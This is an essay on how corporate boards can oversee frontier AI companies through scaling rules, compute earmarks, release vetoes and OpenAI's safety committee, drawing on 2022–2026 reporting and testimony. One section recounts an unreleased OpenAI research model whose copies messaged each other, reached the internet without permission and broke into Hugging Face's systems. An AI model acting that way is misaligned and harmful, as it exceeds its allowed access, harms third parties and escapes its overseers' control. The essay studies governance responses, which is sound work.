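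An April 2026 revision stated more clearly that Anthropic may pause whenever it chooses, and the November delay suggests that this freedom has some value. But a director who thinks the safeguards inadequate will now usually have to persuade colleagues that stopping is wise, whereas under the old rule the director could say that the company had promised to stop.

The amendment procedure did not prevent this. The policy requires the board's approval for changes, so the directors presumably accepted the argument about competitors after consulting the trust. Board control over amendments protects a rule from the chief executive only when the board disagrees with the chief executive about changing it.

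OpenAI's written rules still require it to halt development at Critical, but the company has applied that requirement less strictly than the wording suggests. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. It paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models and an open-ended hold on its largest planned run. On 1 September, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the Critical threshold.

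Whether this complied with the rule depends on what "specified" means. OpenAI can argue that it specified the necessary controls in August and halted whatever fell short of them. A stricter reader would reply that the framework contains no Critical standard, and that OpenAI had expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 18 August the update was still a plan. Both readings are defensible, though the stricter one seems closer to what an ordinary reader would have expected in 2025. Neither August announcement mentions the board or the SSC, so management appears to have chosen between the two readings.

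In the other event behind the August measures, an unreleased OpenAI model that was being tested (not Astra) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A rule that depends on a model's capability gives no protection if the people applying it misjudge that capability.

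OpenAI's new monitoring procedure handles uncertainty better because it makes pausing the default. If the system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The people on call make this decision without waiting for an executive to agree that the problem is serious.

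### Three tests of one rule

OpenAI had a simpler guardrail before it published any framework. The Deployment Safety Board, an internal panel, was supposed to review new models and features before release. Press reports and sworn testimony describe three occasions in 2022 and 2023 when the company broke this rule or came close.

The earliest case concerns features of GPT-4, which was then unreleased. *The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, reports that in the winter of 2022 the directors were discussing three somewhat controversial additions to the model. Altman reportedly told them that the panel had approved all three. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for evidence and found that it had approved only one. It is unclear whether the panel reviewed the other two later. Altman does not appear to have answered this account in any detail, and an honest mistake about the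 paperwork would also fit the facts. Either way, the directors had received a false assurance on a point they could check, and they discovered this because Toner checked it.

On the second occasion, Microsoft ran a version of GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before the panel had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified about this in Musk's lawsuit, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She did not think the model posed a huge risk, but said the company needed to set strong precedents before the technology became more powerful.

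Some employees knew of the test before the directors did. According to a New Yorker article quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, one of them took the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. The magazine reported that Altman had briefed the board for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the missing review "just was kind of completely ignored". The magazine implies that Altman already knew but does not establish when he found out.

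Campbell's testimony does not make clear whether the panel evaluated the model afterwards. A later review could not have served the rule's purpose, because the model was already running outside the company. Under cross-examination by OpenAI's lawyers, Campbell agreed that building very advanced AI probably takes a great deal of money and that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company xAI. She did not dispute what happened in India in either answer.

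The third occasion is the best documented, because Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, described it under oath. She testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the panel. Asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo. Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel, and found that what he and Altman were saying was "not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, 2026, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*).

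Accounts conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo skipped the review. According to AI Directory's summary of her deposition, Murati said she made sure the model went through the panel anyway. She was in a position to know, and she had no obvious reason to invent a detail that makes the episode less damaging to Altman. Her testimony indicates that someone nearly bypassed the rule and she prevented it.

Murati's testimony shows that Altman's statement was wrong, as far as she could establish. It doesn't prove that he knew this, since he might have misunderstood a lawyer. Harrison Dupré's report includes no reply from him about it. Murati now runs a competing company, which is a reason for some caution. But she also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), so she was not simply hostile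 to him.

Each episode exposed a different gap in the rule. With the GPT-4 features, the directors had no routine way to see what the panel had approved. In India, apparently either the rule didn't make clear that a partner's test counted as a release, or nobody enforced it. With GPT-4 Turbo, a claim about the lawyers' opinion nearly served as an exception, although nothing in Murati's account suggests that the legal department had the power to grant one.

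The 2025 framework closes some of these gaps, at least in its written rules. If it is unclear whether the rules cover a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides. OpenAI must document the group's decisions and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. A director in Toner's position would still have to ask, but OpenAI should have a record of the answer.

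### Whether a rule binds the person who can change it

Sceptics argue that a rule doesn't constrain an executive who can interpret or amend it. The executive will follow the rule while it agrees with what they want, then reinterpret or rewrite it once it becomes inconvenient. Much of the record fits this argument. OpenAI decided to revise its framework when a model approached the highest threshold. Anthropic dropped its unconditional commitment when, by its own account, it began to look likely that it would have to stop while others went ahead.

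A smaller case shows the process more clearly because the rule was precise. Anthropic's first policy required a full round of tests every three months, and one round finished three days late. When Anthropic replaced the policy in October 2024, it disclosed this among a handful of lapses, judged that they had posed minimal risk, and extended the interval to six months (Anthropic, 2026). The first policy had also set some details of the tests in advance and required the board to approve evaluations beforehand. Anthropic dropped these requirements in the new version because the best tests changed too often.

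These changes may have been right. Anthropic found that the three-month deadline led teams to prioritise frequent testing over better testing, and a list of tests from 2023 would miss dangers that nobody had thought of then. A rule that no one can amend will eventually require something foolish. But each change replaced something an outsider could verify with something the company has to judge, and a board that knows less than its executives can check whether a deadline was met much more easily than whether a judgement was sound.

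The reply to the sceptics is that written rules work mainly through people other than the executive. All three Deployment Safety Board episodes support this. Toner could catch a false assurance because she could ask to see the panel's approvals. The employee who approached McCauley could call the Indian test a breach because a requirement already existed. Murati only had to find out whether the lawyers had said what Altman claimed, not persuade anyone that GPT-4 Turbo was dangerous. Schizer, testifying for Musk, similarly said that "what matters is the process issue" and that anything requiring a safety review should get one.

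Anthropic's lapses also support the case for guardrails. The public knows that its tests were three days late only because the policy had set a date. If the policy had promised only to test "regularly", the delay would not have been a lapse, and Anthropic would have had nothing to disclose.

The sceptics are right that such rules don't bind as a law does, but the rules still have some effect. Visibility corrected the outcome in one of the three episodes, when a senior executive knew the rule and had the standing to insist on it before the release. In India the directors learned of the breach too late to prevent it, and from a conversation that might easily not have happened. Visibility helps a board only if someone tells the directors in time. Anthropic's current policy makes this somewhat more likely. Staff can report breaches anonymously, the board receives a quarterly update on the reports,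 and a complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer must be able to reach a director. The policy has no matching provision for a complaint about the chief executive, who shares the final decision on every Risk Report.

Some rules are law, so neither executives nor directors can change them. The two companies keep most of their legal obligations in documents separate from their voluntary rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with laws such as the EU's AI Act, while the Preparedness Framework defines OpenAI's own approach to the most serious risks. This separation allows the voluntary rules to go further than the law, but also leaves the company free to change them.

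A board that wanted its rules to bind could control when amendments take effect as well as their content. Anthropic must publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so it can announce a looser rule and rely on it the same day. If amendments applied only to models whose training had not yet begun, the company could still correct a bad rule, but it couldn't change one to allow the release of a finished model. This would occasionally delay a release for no benefit, which seems acceptable if the original rule was worth having.

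Even then, the chief executive would keep some control over how well the rule worked. Under OpenAI's framework, management decides what resources to give to the framework's implementation. Even if the executive cannot amend a threshold, a team needs enough people and computing power to discover that a model has crossed it.

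## Budgets: control of money, computing power and staff

A board that controls the budget can influence safety work without judging any particular model. At an AI company, the budget covers computing power as well as cash. Safety research and product development compete for the same chips, and when chips are scarce, extra money may not buy more of them in time.

### Three uses of a budget

Suppose management asks for $10 billion to develop its next model. The board could respond with:

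- A ceiling. It approves only $6 billion, so the company builds a smaller model or takes longer.
- An earmark. It approves the full amount, but reserves $2 billion worth of chip time for safety research.
- Staged funding. It releases $3 billion now and the rest once outside testers have failed to break into the systems that will hold the model.

A spending ceiling slows safe and dangerous projects alike, but directors need little technical knowledge to set one. It also loosens as chips and methods improve. If the cost of a given model halves every year, $6 billion buys in the second year what $12 billion bought in the first. An earmark does less to slow development. It is meant to stop managers who need chips for a launch from taking them from work that earns nothing.

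Staged funding suits directors who know less than the executive, because the board releases more money only after seeing evidence it can check. But the pressure to continue grows with the amount already spent. A board that has released $9 billion of a $10 billion budget will not want to waste it by refusing the rest, so the hardest conditions should come early.

### How spending decisions reach the board

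Directors usually question and vote on a budget once a year, after management has drafted it. Management then spends within the approved totals, often with some freedom to move money between them. An annual vote is too infrequent to control computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that OpenAI reassessed its teams' computing budgets every quarter and that researchers could request extra "flex" capacity in between. A board that approves one annual figure for research takes no part in those decisions.

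Between budget approvals, spending thresholds determine which contracts go to the board. A company might let its finance chief sign contracts of up to $50 million and its chief executive up to $500 million, and send anything larger to the directors. The threshold has to count a contract's whole value on the day of signing. OpenAI's agreement with Oracle was worth $300 billion over five years but did not start until 2027, according to *OpenAI Signs $300B Cloud Deal With Oracle to Expand Stargate Data Centers* (Bowden, 2025). A threshold based on current-year spending could have missed it entirely. The company should also add related contracts together, or an executive could split one large purchase into several small ones.

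Ordinary accounts would not have shown the directors the scale of OpenAI's purchase commitments either. At the end of March 2026 the company had no debt and less than $750 million in lease liabilities, and its capital spending for the quarter was only $46 million. But it had about $665 billion in purchase commitments that did not appear as debt, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s suspiciously clean balance sheet is about to get a hard look*. This need not be improper, because companies commonly leave future purchases off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers. Directors therefore need a separate list of what the company has promised to buy.

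A board can go further and make a spending decision a reserved matter, even if the budget allows it. The nonprofit's safety powers give it less control over spending. Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that the SSC can require safeguards, and the SSC might make OpenAI pay for a costly one on a particular model. It would be harder to use that power to fund years of research on models that do not yet exist. The company's own board could reserve such funding decisions for itself by a majority vote.

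### The 20% pledge

The best test of an earmark began in July 2023, when OpenAI announced its superalignment team. The team was to find ways to control future AI systems smarter than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, led it with the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

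Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to that. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary quarterly budget, and OpenAI's leadership repeatedly refused its requests for more. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals of flex capacity, and that Murati helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, The New Yorker in April 2026 put the team's share of computing power at about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

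OpenAI refused the team's requests for more chips while the team was far below the fifth of the company's chips it had been promised. This counts against the explanation that a team of about 25 people couldn't have used that many. The team published one substantial paper, on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

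Five of Kahn's sources said the team's shortages of computing power became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman, lost his board seat and stopped working at the company. His departure left the team without the only member who had enough influence to argue for its chips. But another source said the shortages had been there from the beginning. If the five are right, the team's computing power depended more on Sutskever's standing than on the pledge.

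Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into the four years and reassigned its remaining members. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models under development than on theories about future ones. In the reply as Kahn reported it, they gave no figure for the team's computing power.

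OpenAI also said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, saw some merit in this but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Safety researchers may well learn more by working beside the people who build the models. But if they no longer form a separate group, it is harder to say who should receive resources earmarked for safety. In 2026 Altman told The New Yorker that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

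Only a majority of the board could have enforced the pledge, by instructing management to carry it out and report to the board quarterly. Neither Kahn nor Tech Brew mentions such an instruction. Any single director could have asked for the allocation figures, and Sutskever, as co-leader of the team, presumably knew them. The team probably had no legal claim, because OpenAI had made a public statement of intent, not a contract with its researchers.

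Even a determined majority would first have had to settle what OpenAI had promised. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the remainder in the fourth. Under the last interpretation, the share The New Yorker reported would have been roughly on schedule, and nobody could have proved a breach before mid-2027, had the team survived until then.

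### How 20% shrinks, and how to stop it

If a company has 100,000 chips when it makes such a pledge and doubles its capacity every year, over four years it can use 100,000, 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 chips, or 1.5 million chip-years in total. The table shows what a safety team would receive, in thousands of chip-years at the speed of the company's standard chip.

| Meaning of "20%" | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Share of four-year total |
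|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of each year's capacity | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 20% |
| 20% of the original chips, every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 5.3% |
| 20% of the original chips, spread as 5% a year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.3% |
| 5% a year, on chips a quarter as fast | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.3% |
| 1% a year with the rest due in year 4, but the team closes after year 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.2% |

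The most generous reading gives the team 100 times as much as the least generous. OpenAI's phrase "secured to date" makes the reading in the top row less likely, because it fixes the total at what the company had in July 2023. Fixing the total is reasonable for a company that cannot predict its growth, but the team's share falls every year the company grows.

A board that wanted an earmark it could enforce would have to settle these points in writing:

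1. The total. The earmark is 20% of all computing power used for research and training, owned or rented. It leaves out chips that serve customers, since demand for those changes daily. If a company has 1,000 units of capacity and uses 400 for customers, the safety team gets 120 units, not 200. Management may not reclassify a training run as customer service.
2. The date. The company measures average use over each quarter, based on the capacity it has then. It adds any shortfall to the next quarter's amount.
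3. The chips. The team gets the same mix of chip generations as the company's largest training run, with equally fast connections between them, and other teams cannot interrupt its jobs.
4. The purpose. The earmark pays for research into controlling and testing future models. Routine tests before a release come out of the product's budget. Otherwise the approach Altman and Brockman described in 2024 could use up the whole earmark.
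5. The report. Staff who run the data centres send usage logs to the SSC and the head of safety at the same time, and an outside auditor checks them every year.
6. The consequence. If the company falls more than a tenth short two quarters in a row, it may not start another large training run until it has made up the difference.

Suppose research and training use 600 units in one quarter. The company owes the safety team a fifth of that, 120, but delivers only 90. Next quarter the total rises to 700, so the company owes 140 plus the missing 30, or 170. If it delivers only 110, it is 60 short, and the next large run has to wait. The directors can work this out from these numbers without assessing anyone's research.

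Executives would object that a fixed share stops them from moving chips in an emergency and encourages the team to waste what it cannot use. The board could meet both concerns by letting the head of safety, but not management, return unused capacity for a week at a time. A more serious limitation is that the earmark does not ensure good research, since a mediocre team could use all 120 units and learn little.

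### Closing or moving a safety team

Computing power does not help a team that has been disbanded. Rosie Campbell, who testified about the Indian test of GPT-4, worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which considered how prepared the company and the world were for AI as capable as people. She left in 2024 after OpenAI disbanded the team, according to NeuronFeed, a news site. She testified that the company had been very research-focused when she joined and that "over time it became more like a product-focused organization".

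A board is unlikely to notice such closures through an annual budget vote. Moving 25 superalignment researchers to other teams may not change the payroll or headcount, and it costs too little to reach a spending threshold. The board would have to look at who does the work and whom they report to.

In August 2026, OpenAI and the Financial Times disagreed over whether the company still had a preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face weeks before. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The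 Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both sides agree that senior staff took responsibility for separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. Constantin objected that no single team now assessed the risks together, although Jain's role may address that if she has enough staff and time to combine the work. A board could avoid the argument over the word "disbanded" by requiring its approval to close, merge or split the group that assesses catastrophic risk, or to change whom it reports to. The July reorganisation would then have needed approval by either side's account.

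Management can also weaken a team by dismissing its members. In October 2026 OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak, saying a thorough investigation had found that they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The researchers argued that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Directors cannot sensibly approve every dismissal, but they could require board approval for dismissing the head of safety and a report on other dismissals.

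### Money the company has already promised

A board can withhold only money that the company has not already committed, and OpenAI has committed a great deal. In November, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counted $730.4 billion in signed OpenAI computing contracts, with capped contracts included at their maximum value. PitchBook (2026), a research firm for investors, had put the company's infrastructure obligations at over $1.15 trillion in April. Its figure was probably higher because it included looser agreements with chip makers. The target for computing spending that OpenAI gave investors rose from about $600 billion in February to $856 billion in July, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026).

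These commitments are large even for OpenAI. PitchBook calculated that the Oracle contract alone requires $60 billion a year from 2027, when OpenAI's net revenue is projected to be $53 billion. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company expected to spend $45 billion more cash than it took in during 2026, and another $40 billion in 2027. Investors have to cover much of the gap. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*), which would last about three months at the 2026 rate.

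This dependence makes a ceiling risky. Directors generally have to authorise new shares, so in principle they could raise money in stages and attach safety conditions to each stage. But investors who expect rapid growth may refuse to fund a company that grows more slowly, and the company would still owe its suppliers. Investors showed in November 2023 that they could put pressure on the board.

An investor's contract can also remove a safety option directly. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building advanced AI safely, and to start helping it. Amodei worked at OpenAI when Microsoft invested in 2019 and now runs a competitor. He wrote in private notes that Microsoft had obtained a veto over any merger with such a rival, according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation. If the notes are accurate, OpenAI's directors could no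 longer keep the promise without Microsoft's consent.

#### What the directors approved

The public record does not show which of OpenAI's computing contracts its directors voted on. As of November 2026, OpenAI had made no public filing of its own, so unlike Anthropic, it had not had to publish the contracts' terms. One large commitment, $250 billion for Microsoft's Azure cloud service, was part of the October 2025 reorganisation, so the directors almost certainly accepted it. There is no comparable evidence that they voted on the $300 billion Oracle contract.

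Altman chaired the board of Helion, a fusion-power company, until March 2026. He testified that he had recused himself from OpenAI's dealings with Helion, by which he meant "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", according to GeekWire. Someone else must therefore have approved a 2024 agreement that gave OpenAI the opportunity to buy power later, but the testimony does not establish that it was the board. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote in a letter to Altman that the new board had reportedly created an audit committee to review such conflicts of interest but had not disclosed the details.

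In April 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's directors were scrutinising data-centre deals the company had already signed and urging more caution about new ones. According to Bisnow's *OpenAI's Slowing Growth Triggers Wall Street Data Center Jitters*, the Journal also reported that Sarah Friar, the finance chief, feared OpenAI might be unable to pay if revenue grew too slowly. Quartz (2026) reported that directors questioned Altman's drive for still more computing power. In a statement quoted in The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*, Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous" and said they were "totally aligned on buying as much compute as we can". They denied a split between executives but did not address the directors' actions.

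If the directors wanted lower spending, the later figures show little sign of it. The July plan was $256 billion above February's. Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reported that Friar said in November that OpenAI would press ahead with its data-centre expansion. The plan might have grown even more without the directors. The reported concern was whether OpenAI could pay, not whether its models were safe. A safety-focused director may find the finance chief a useful ally on spending, but only while caution also makes financial sense.

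#### Whether the contracts prevent a slowdown

OpenAI has scaled back some of its projects. In March and April 2026, OpenAI and Oracle cancelled an expansion in Abilene, Texas, and OpenAI paused a British project and withdrew from a Norwegian lease. Bisnow attributed the Texas cancellation to financing problems and changed forecasts of demand. PitchBook's statement that OpenAI's commitments "do not flex downward" is therefore too strong for its projects as a whole. However, it is unclear how much of its $730.4 billion in signed commitments OpenAI could cancel, because most of its contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms.

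Anthropic's disclosures show how restrictive such terms can be. AIStockWire classed $441.7 billion of Anthropic's $671.5 billion in contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft that are due whether or not Anthropic uses the computing power. Anthropic can leave those three deals if the supplier fails to fix a material breach, and it can drop parts of the Microsoft deal that are not delivered. Those grounds do not include a decision by Anthropic's board that training has become too dangerous. Another $218 billion is partly cancelable, so suppliers sometimes accept flexibility. Directors could ask for a right to postpone deliveries on safety grounds, but only before the company signs.

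Once a contract is in force, the board can still control how the company uses the chips. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run in August 2026, and Anthropic delayed its next model in November, while both had enormous computing commitments. But at $60 billion a year, leaving all the Oracle capacity unused for six weeks would cost about $6.9 billion. The cost falls sharply if the chips can serve customers or run safety research in the meantime. Before approving a contract, directors should therefore ask what else the company could do with the capacity if they stopped a training run.

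## Release vetoes: the power to stop or delay a product

Blocking a model when it is ready for release is expensive, because the company has already paid to build it and loses sales with every week of delay. But directors also have more evidence then than at any earlier stage, because staff have tested the finished model. People usually call a board's power over this decision a veto, although the word covers several powers of very different strength.

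### What happens if the directors say nothing

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on a Friday. On Wednesday, management sends the four directors on the board's safety committee a 200-page report on the model's dangers. One director is on a long flight, one has read only the summary, and the other two have doubts they cannot yet put into words. Nobody calls a vote. Whether the model launches on Friday depends on which power the committee has.

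| Power | What the directors can do | If they say nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | Give or withhold the consent that every release needs | The model waits |
| Veto | Forbid a release | The model goes out |
| Power to delay | Hold a release until the company meets a condition | The model goes out |
| Power to reverse | Overturn management's decision, before or after the launch | The model goes out and stays out |
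| Right to be briefed | Hear the evidence and ask questions | The model goes out |

Prior approval makes each release a reserved matter, so management has to collect the votes, whereas under a veto the opponents do. This can make a large difference even if the directors' opinions stay the same. Suppose each of the four directors is as likely to object as to approve, they decide independently, and the committee acts by majority. A veto needs three objections, so the committee holds the model back 31% of the time. Prior approval needs three votes in favour, so the committee holds it back 69% of the time. Real directors talk to each other, which would narrow the gap, but a committee of four can still split evenly, in which case the model is released under a veto and held back under prior approval.

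The strength of a power to delay a release depends on who decides whether the company has met the condition for ending the delay. If the directors decide, they can keep a model back for as long as they like, so the power may be as strong as a veto. If management decides, it can end the delay by announcing that it has fixed the problem, which may leave the board with hardly any power.

The power to reverse a release decision weakens with time. Before launch, it works like a veto. After launch, withdrawing the model would hurt customers who have built products on it. A company that runs the model on its own servers can still switch it off, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work), nobody can recall the copies.

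Anthropic's directors mostly have the right to be briefed, with prior approval only where the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk.

### How OpenAI's committee got its powers

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, let the company's leadership make decisions but said that the board "holds the right to reverse decisions". Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman* correctly took this to mean that the board would have the final say on releasing superhuman AI, though directors already had the final say under Delaware law. The framework's more useful addition was a monthly report to the board from the preparedness team, but this could come too late for the board to stop a launch. If a launch followed two weeks after leadership's decision, the board would receive no monthly report in between about half the time.

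The board created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024. Its job, according to OpenAI (2024), was "making recommendations to the full Board", so it could not stop anything by itself. Its nine original members were four directors, including Altman, and five senior employees, among them the chief scientist and the head of preparedness. Six of the nine were therefore Altman or people who worked for him. This membership suited a 90-day review of the company's procedures, because the employees knew the models, but it would have been poorly suited to restraining the chief executive.

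In September 2024 the board turned the SSC into an independent oversight committee without Altman or the employees. Its chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) promised that company leadership would brief the committee on safety tests for "major model releases". It also gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to "delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". OpenAI did not define a major release, say who would judge whether it had addressed a concern, or make clear whether the committee could order a delay without the rest of the board.

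OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), agreed in October, confirms that the SSC itself can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The Delaware Department of Justice obtained nearly the same wording that month and described the committee as a "critical decision maker" on safety and security. The attorneys general can enforce these terms, which makes them harder to abandon than a promise in a company blog post. OpenAI's nonprofit can still change the SSC's authority, but it must give California advance notice of any material change.

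The California memorandum also promises the SSC "an effective approval right, consistent with current practice" over the company's actions on safety and security. That phrase may combine two different defaults. An approval right normally means that nothing happens without consent, but the practice OpenAI had described in public was a briefing plus a power to delay, under which a model is released unless the committee acts to delay it. Which default applies is presumably set out in a contract between the nonprofit and the company, and in a board resolution of 15 September 2024 on the committee's authority. OpenAI has published neither, as Not For Private Gain noted in September 2026.

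### Training, internal use and partners

The agreements plainly cover public releases, but it is less certain that they cover training. The SSC oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", and development must include training. But the strongest measure the agreements name is halting a release. A director could argue that pausing a dangerous training run is a safety measure the committee may require. That argument seems good, since the approval right covers the company's actions on safety in general. Management could reply that the attorneys general would have said so if they had meant to let a committee stop training.

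Internal deployment raises the same difficulty. The agreements do not define "deployment", so it is not clear that OpenAI needs the committee's consent to use a model internally. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does apply to models the company uses only internally, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, but the separate framework OpenAI wrote to comply with the law deals largely with models it offers to outsiders.

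The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 showed how much can go wrong before anyone proposes a release. The model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In late May an internal team saw copies of the model leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. The people who handled the next incident in July did not understand the significance of this. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required", Not For Private Gain reported. On 4 July the models' activity crashed an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt it and restarted the tests within days, and by 11 July the models were running their own code on Hugging Face's machines.

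OpenAI could have stopped at any of these points, but none of them involved a launch, so a committee that meets to review launches would have had nothing to review. It is not public whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier escapes.

A different gap is that the SSC oversees only OpenAI and its "controlled affiliates". These do not include Microsoft, which has rights to OpenAI's models until 2032. The committee could probably object to OpenAI giving Microsoft a model, since that is OpenAI's own act, but Microsoft decides what to do with a model it already has. To prevent a repeat of the Indian test of GPT-4, the directors would have to learn of the handover beforehand and treat it as a safety decision, even if nobody at OpenAI called it a release.

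### How an unused veto can work

A committee that never refuses a release may still be restraining the chief executive. The economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal explained why in the late 1970s, using a model in which officials propose a budget and voters can only accept or reject it. The same reasoning applies when a chief executive proposes a release and the board's approval is required.

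Suppose a model's safeguards are rated from 0 to 10. The executive would like to release at level 2, because stronger safeguards take time and annoy customers. The directors would like level 8 and consider a release at level 5 no better or worse than no release, so they will reject anything below 5 and accept 5 or more. An executive who knows this proposes 5, and the directors approve. The model is released with safeguards three levels stronger than the executive wanted, though the minutes would record only a proposal and its approval.

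The directors still get much less than they wanted. Whoever writes the proposal can move the result towards their own preference until the other side would rather have nothing. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters who reject the officials' budget get a fixed fallback, and the worse that fallback is for them, the more the officials can ask for. For a board, the fallback is no release. If the executive persuades the directors that a careless rival will launch next week anyway, holding back looks less worthwhile, and they may settle for 4. The executive then proposes 4, and the board gets a worse result even though its formal powers haven't changed.

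The default also affects what the executive proposes. Suppose the directors have to act to stop a release, and would accept safeguards one level weaker to avoid a hurried vote and a quarrel with management. The executive can then propose level 4. If the directors can only reverse a launch, and would accept safeguards two levels weaker to avoid taking a product away from its users, the executive can propose level 3. If they have only the right to be briefed, the executive releases at level 2 and informs them.

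OpenAI's committee can require particular safety measures as well as accept or refuse a release. If the directors know what level 8 would involve, they can demand it, and they will get it as long as the executive would rather release at 8 than not at all. But specifying better safeguards takes much more knowledge than rejecting poor ones. The SSC's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence in September 2026 that the nonprofit had any staff of its own to help them oversee the company.

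*The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that Kolter said in November 2025 that OpenAI's safety committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". He declined to say whether it had ever done so, because its proceedings were confidential. On 12 May 2026, he testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay", as quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for more data before its final review, which had also delayed models. He said that nobody had pushed back.

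This is the best public evidence that OpenAI's directors have restrained management. In the simple model, the board never refuses, because the executive knows exactly what it will accept. Two formal requests suggest that management misjudged the committee or missed something the committee noticed. Either way, the committee asked for more than management had offered. Requests for data also caused delays. If a launch waits while the directors read, they have something close to the power of prior approval in practice, whatever the unpublished contract says.

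But Kolter did not name the models or say how long the delays lasted, at least in the passages Not For Private Gain describes. He could have meant a two-day wait for a missing chart or a two-month wait for better safeguards. He also had some reason to present the committee as active, since he is a director of the organisation that Musk was suing. The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee never asked management to give up much. And he testified before the Hugging Face attack and before OpenAI announced that Astra might have reached the Critical threshold, so his testimony does not cover what the SSC did when the stakes were higher.

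### When the board hears 5 and the truth is 3

The restraint in the example depends on the directors knowing what they are approving. If the executive tells them that the safeguards are at level 5 when they are at 3, the directors approve the release and the minutes look the same as before, but the model is released with safeguards they would have rejected. The veto then raises the safeguards by one level instead of three.

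An executive's temptation to overstate the safeguards depends on the risk of discovery. If an executive gains 2 by overstating them successfully and loses 10 when the board finds out, the executive benefits on average whenever the chance of discovery is below one in six. The chance may well be lower than that if the board has no testers of its own. The board can reduce the temptation by commissioning its own tests or by making the consequences of discovery worse for the executive.

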